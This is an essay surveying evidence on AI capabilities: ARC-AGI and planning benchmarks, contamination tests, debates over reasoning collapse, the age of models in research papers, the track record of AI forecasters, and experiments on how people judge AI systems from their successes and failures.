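François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

In his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that people acquire early, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

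Ordinary language models did badly on Chollet's ARC benchmark for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. It had trained on many of the public practice tasks, which the rules allow, though Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to discount such practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at 52 cents a task, as thezvi reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Cost matters because Chollet's definition concerns efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

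Harder versions of ARC-AGI followed. The best entry in the 2025 contest for ARC-AGI-2 reached 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), but contest entries must run on limited hardware. In February 2026 Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3, released the next month, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

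In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. Both scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap doesn't show progress over time. The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is better evidence of Astra's capability, but only if OpenAI didn't design those features around games like these.

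The results refute the claim that deep learning could not succeed on ARC-AGI. They do not undermine Chollet's argument about skill and practice, because it never depended on machines failing. Critics can also object, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* does, that the tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) usefully proposes checking whether a model that has solved a grid can reuse the same rule in closely related tasks.

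### Can language models plan?

Planning puzzles have exact rules, so a program can check every answer. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, taken from the PlanBench benchmark. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them. When the researchers changed the words to disguise the same problems, no ordinary model reached 5%. The rules were the same, so this was good evidence that the models relied on familiar words.

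OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model then one week old, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and gave complete but invalid plans for 54. A conventional planning program solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

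*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a later and much harder test, which used 360 newly generated problems from eight kinds of puzzle. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and the planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
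|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the disguise, so earlier exposure may have helped. On the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 plain ones. This makes it hard to argue that Gemini only matches familiar words.

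The claim that language models can't plan is therefore false for puzzles like these. The models still use far more computing than the planners, and Gemini did poorly on some puzzles, such as one about planetary rovers. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Their results also don't show whether newer models are better at recognising impossible puzzles.

### Sums with new numbers, and how to test for contamination

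Researchers can check for contamination by rewording the published questions, writing fresh ones, or keeping a set private.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates, then filled in different names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that really works through the problems should do about equally well on the original and on every new version.

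Many models scored lower when the names and numbers in maths problems were changed. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range for the new versions, and one model's scores on its best and worst versions differed by more than 12 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Contamination of the training data would explain this, since a memorised answer is still correct when a name changes but not when a number does. An unreliable method of solving the problems could produce the same pattern even if the models had never seen the questions. GPT-4o's score hardly fell, so the problem was not universal even in 2024.

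The researchers also added irrelevant details, as in the problem about Oliver's small kiwis. Scores fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview's fell by about 17.5%. They took this as evidence that models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically. That is possible, but schoolchildren also try to use every number in a question, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), padding without numbers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so extra length alone doesn't explain the errors.

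Instead of altering old questions, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new set, which suggests that they had overfitted to the published questions, but the leading models showed little sign of this. Keeping questions private protects a test for longer, but not completely, because when a model is tested over the internet, the company that runs it receives the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets "semi-private" for this reason.

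None of these checks rules out heavy practice on the same type of problem. Corrêa and colleagues' problems were new to Gemini, but it had probably been trained on plenty of other Blocksworld problems. Such practice would count against the claim that a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, but not against the claim that it can solve puzzles of this type.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7, ten take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

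The models did well on small puzzles but solved none above a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less intermediate text, although they had room for more. Including the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude and later described as a joke. It contained errors but made two good objections. Some of the larger puzzles required more text than the models could produce. At about ten tokens a move, a solution with 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed also had no solution.

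The length limit can't explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, where the moves take only about 10,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

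A sudden collapse also doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time, while one that gets each move right 99.99% of the time will finish 90% of the time. Small gains in reliability can therefore let a model solve much longer puzzles before it collapses. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 could write a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a puzzle about lifts. That puzzle is more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi, but the plan shows that language models can sometimes produce very long correct sequences without tools.

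### Which repairs were general?

Some weaknesses disappeared on new questions as well as old ones, while for others the evidence covers little more than the published examples.

| Claim | Date | Evidence then | Later result | How far the repair extends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has little to offer on common sense (Marcus) | 2018 | No system near human level at open-ended inference | Chatbots answer such questions routinely | General for everyday questions |
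| Simple sums are beyond any pure language model (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | GPT-2 fails "three plus five" | GPT-3 adds two-digit numbers | General for short sums |
| GPT-3 doesn't notice nonsense (Hofstadter) | 2022 | Confident answers about impossible events | Later chatbots reportedly pass | Clear only for the published examples |
| Language models can't plan (Valmeekam and colleagues) | 2024 | Under 5% on disguised problems | 231 of 360 harder disguised problems | General for solvable puzzles with exact rules |
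| Models copy patterns instead of reasoning (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | 2024 | Lower scores with new numbers or irrelevant details | Models solve far harder maths | Probably general for new numbers, unclear for irrelevant details |
| Reasoning collapses on large puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | 2025 | No correct answers above a certain size | A valid plan of 1,729 steps | Partial, and depends on the puzzle |

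### How old are the models in new studies?

Retests like Corrêa and colleagues' are uncommon. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model. When a study appeared, the newest model in it was typically 281 days old. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Iacono chose the studies by hand and was the only person who coded them, with help from a language model, so these figures describe only his sample.

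In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026. They compared the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly eight months of progress at the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024. The gap grew by about four points a year.

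The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give a test date, and for those the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. But these figures leave out the months between testing and publication. In early 2026, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, was still the model that most often performed best in a paper.

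The wording of papers makes this worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. A reader who sees that "AI" fails at diagnosis may be unable to tell that the study tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

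An old model's failure doesn't show that a new one would succeed. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies and didn't confirm their hypothesis that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best. Some findings also last longer than others. Iacono points out that a result about how far students trust a chatbot may hold for years, while a claim about what AI can't do may be out of date after the next release.

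A reader who relies on the latest paper can therefore misjudge current models even when the paper is accurate. A journal article published in July 2026 with Iacono's median delay would cover models from about June 2025. It could accurately report that GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 205. Reading ten such articles would not correct the reader's mistake and would probably make them more confident in it.

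## Have forecasters expected too much or too little progress?

Forecasters have expected both too much and too little progress. Their errors are easier to measure than those of critics who say a machine can't do something, because such critics rarely have to name a date. The founders of AI expected far too much, and in the 2010s prominent people expected machines to take over driving and radiology much too soon. Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Their record on how useful AI would be at work is mixed, and people who expected it to transform the whole economy by now were too early.

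### The founders' forecasts

Critics often quote Herbert Simon to show that AI researchers overpromise. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years and that one would soon write music of real aesthetic value. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a person could. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

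Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found that later writers often exaggerate them. In the passage around his prediction, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services, where machines would have the smallest advantage. The most extreme forecast, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 Life magazine article that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". Even without the Life quotation, the founders' forecasts were much too optimistic.

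The optimists who published forecasts didn't speak for everyone in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong, and by most definitions so was the second, but the largest group was right. Muehlhauser suspects sceptics had less reason to publish a date. Optimists also became quieter after the disappointments of the early 1970s, and a later search found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

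In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Many forecasters were probably choosing a delay that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. But these predictions are a poor sample of opinion. In a version of the collection with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger had interviewed.

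### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

Hinton's advice depended on a forecast that programs would learn to read scans well and an assumption that such programs could do a radiologist's job. Programs did become good at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, compare the images with the patient's history, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the report. A hospital also still has to check that a program works on its own patients and equipment.

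Carmakers also expected too much progress on self-driving cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened, and today's driverless taxis are still far from replacing drivers everywhere.

Forecasters who watched a successful demonstration learned that a car could drive itself, but not whether it could do so reliably enough for a taxi service. Suppose a car completes 99.9% of its trips without a serious mistake. It would look perfect in almost any demonstration, but if a fleet of these cars made 100,000 trips a day, about 100 of those trips would include a serious mistake.

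### Two surveys, six years apart

The best evidence on what AI researchers expected is a survey that Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022. Respondents, who had all published at one of two leading conferences, estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared both sets of answers with what had happened by early 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did very well. By his count, AI reached six milestones earlier than their median forecast, and six others either came later or were still unmet after the forecast date. The only result outside their 90% confidence range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

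The 2022 group badly underestimated progress. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the group's median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. AI had already reached some of them when the researchers answered. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

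Alexander's explanation is that the researchers gave similar delays in both years. In 2016 they placed medium-hard tasks five to ten years away, which was about right. In 2022 they placed many of the same tasks at a similar distance, although some were by then only months away. The median forecast date became three years later between the surveys. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had kept their original dates, and become six years later if they had kept the same delays.

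The accuracy of the 2016 group was therefore partly luck, and other answers in that survey support this. Researchers gave a median date of 2061 when asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when asked about machines that could do every occupation. Grace had meant these as two ways of asking the same question. The 77-year difference suggests that many respondents made up an answer on the spot.

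### Forecasting benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade than milestone forecasts because they predict a number. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025, as he recalls in *AI forecasting two years in*. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

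For June 2022, forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. They were close on a video-recognition test (73.0% predicted, 75.3% achieved) and slightly too optimistic about a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering (70.4% predicted, 66.6% achieved).

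The contest had weaknesses. Prizes averaged about $20 per forecaster for each question, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. The record MATH score also came out on 30 June, the last day that counted, so a delay of one day would have made the forecasters look much better. But Steinhardt had also paid an experienced forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 score was already near the upper quarter of that forecast's range.

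A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
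|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Giving a low probability to one event that then happens is not necessarily a mistake, but doing so for four is stronger evidence of one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the specialists. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the true ratio is much smaller, though it still favours the specialists on AI. Across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

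These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was 10,000. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the existing trend, and there was no sign that even the median of everyone's forecasts beat that rule.

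Forecasters had not always underestimated AI. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting, had 64 settled questions about AI by July 2021. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of them that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

### When enthusiasts forecast

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecasts were close to the best scores at the end of the year on most benchmarks, according to a comparison by Epoch AI. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

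| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
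| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was under way, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The respondents who answered afterwards had far less progress left to predict. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents may have been too optimistic about the quality of the benchmark as well as about the models. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

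Respondents forecast danger less accurately. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, graded his own forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the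 end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

Todd published in October, which biases the comparison. A record score can only rise, so by October a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this bias to explain. Todd blames most of his error on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and the faster trend continued.

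AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd thought there was a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has not yet been fully vetted, and a mathematician steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so it is debatable whether either meets the exact terms of the question. Even so, 2054 now looks too late as a central estimate.

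Forecasters may also have expected too little progress in forecasting itself. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI and superforecasters were level. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

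Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. The test includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, which suit machines, and several AIs enter every two weeks, so one might win by chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to comparing new models with people who answered different questions in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its objections to the claim of parity are fair. They don't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines forecast the same events.

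### Usefulness at work

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that people will get more done. Between February and June 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Before starting, they expected AI to cut task time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

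The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Outside specialists were further off: economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The experiment was small and covered people who knew their code unusually well, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. But it is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, even while using it.

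METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. According to Dubach, it covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first experiment finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extended to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

In the new experiment, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The first experiment had largely avoided this problem. If AI helps most on the tasks that were held back, the new experiment missed the largest time savings. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was unreliable and probably too low. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says that AI probably speeds programmers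 up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools.

Forecasts based on benchmarks can also overstate how useful AI will be. Naam compared OpenAI's internal records with extrapolations of METR's time horizon. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those extrapolations implied.

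Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

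The pattern continued in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. Revenue is evidence that customers want the product, but it doesn't measure how much work the product saves them. The programmers in METR's first experiment, for example, would probably have kept paying for tools that slowed them down.

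### The wider economy

People who expected AI to change society quickly have so far been wrong more often than those who expected it to improve quickly. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania credits the AI industry with being right about the pace of improvement but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment, but he and most other forecasters had correctly expected none by now.

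Enthusiasts also expected the public to care more than it did. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects can't be graded yet. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the years to 2030. All the groups expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Even if progress was rapid, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about AI's benchmark scores could still be right about growth, because growth also depends on how quickly businesses change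 the way they work.

### Grading AI 2027

Few forecasts have covered all these subjects in as much detail as *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI does more and more of AI research until, in late 2027, it is far more capable than people. Many readers dismissed the scenario as science fiction when it came out.

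Todd cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. At 80% of the scenario's pace, an event it places 12 months after publication would happen after 15. That is a small error by the standards of this field, although the project was assessing its own forecast. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario assumed. Its leading company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But the abilities that Naam measured at OpenAI have grown much more slowly than the scenario implies.

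The scenario's central prediction is still open. Kokotajlo now says that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people now treat the possibility too much like a baseline. The scenario was roughly right about 2025 and 2026, but this is only limited evidence in its favour, because most of what it got right would also have happened if existing trends had continued, and its forecast for 2027 requires much faster progress than those trends.

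## How do people learn from an AI system's successes and failures?

Forecasters usually have past scores to work from, but most people judge AI by a few answers they have seen it give. Researchers can study this kind of judgement closely in experiments, where they control what each participant sees and know how well the system performs. Participants infer too much from some results and too little from others.

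### Why one failure is hard to interpret

ChatGPT has passed a business-school exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who couldn't count the letters would be very unlikely to pass the exam. A language model processes tokens instead of letters, so it can make spelling mistakes that are unrelated to its ability in business. This mix of success at tasks people find hard and failure at tasks people find easy is called uneven capability, or jaggedness. It makes AI hard to judge because people have learned from dealing with one another that someone who fails at an easy task will probably fail at harder ones.

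In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) describe this habit with a simple model. An observer assumes that a person has one level of ability in a subject and that each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success at a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, because people with low ability rarely manage it, and failure at an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because people with high ability rarely fail it.

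This works well for school tests. The trouble starts when the observer judges an AI system by what is hard for people, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

At λ = 0 the observer knows exactly which tasks are hard for the system, and at λ = 1 the observer assumes they are the tasks that are hard for people.

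Suppose a system has answered 80 out of 100 easy sums correctly and 80 out of 100 hard problems. An observer who hasn't seen this record thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is strong at maths and a 20% chance that it is weak. The observer expects these success rates, which might be reasonable for people:

| | Easy sum | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at maths | 99% | 90% |
| Weak at maths | 80% | 40% |

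An observer thinks an AI system is 80% likely to be strong, in which case it would solve 90% of hard problems, and 20% likely to be weak, in which case it would solve 40%. The observer's estimate for a hard problem is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, which happens to be right. The system then fails an easy sum, which is 20 times as likely if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is strong fall from 4:1 to 1:5, or 17%, and the observer's estimate for the next hard problem drops to 48%. Failing a hard problem would have lowered the estimate only to 60%. But even with the new failure included, the system's record is still 160 out of 201, or just under 80%.

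Part of that drop comes from not knowing the record. Another observer might be just as unsure about the system but know that how hard a problem is for people makes no difference to it. This observer would expect a strong system to solve 90% of all problems and a weak one 40%, and the failed sum would lower their estimate to 60%. The other 12 points come from assuming that a sum that is easy for people is also easy for the system.

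### Maths problems and parenting advice

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used answered 82% correctly, and it failed about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to get 80% right on average, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Later in the experiment, participants saw one of ChatGPT's results and then revised their prediction for a different, hard question. A failure on a typical easy question lowered their estimate by about five points more than a failure on a typical hard one. A success on a hard question raised it by about 13 points more than a success on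 an easy one. People therefore reasoned roughly as in the model, though an easy failure had a much smaller effect than in the example above.

A second experiment tested whether practice would correct the mistake. People had solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of a harder set, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easier set to people and the harder set to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices, saw the result of each, and then chose a final policy. Of the 59 who dealt with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo, 34% gave it all the problems. When the researchers called the same AI a "black box", 15% of 58 participants did so. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the "black box" group.

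The groups were small. In an earlier run with 309 participants, the black box also reduced over-use, but it didn't lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard for people. The result still suggests that making an AI seem human can encourage people to judge it as they would a person.

The researchers also showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They chose pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit it doesn't help but is at least about car seats, while advice on baby food is baffling. After seeing the understandable mistakes, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link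 to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (3.3% and 1.3%). Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and parents had found most of its answers very useful, so the difference between the groups came from the mistakes they saw.

Human difficulty can be a useful guide to how well an AI system will perform. Models generally succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. Someone who knows nothing else about a system can reasonably start from what people find hard, but it is a mistake to keep relying on that when the system's own results show a different pattern.

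### From one answer to another

If an AI system has a single ability in a subject, its result on one task is also evidence about every other task in that subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested how far people generalise in practice. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

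For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. That is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To learn more from each participant, the researchers then focused on pairs that were more likely to cause a change. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

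Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can lead to worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user soon learns this, gives it only arithmetic, and always gets the right answer. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve some advanced problems, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets some wrong answers.

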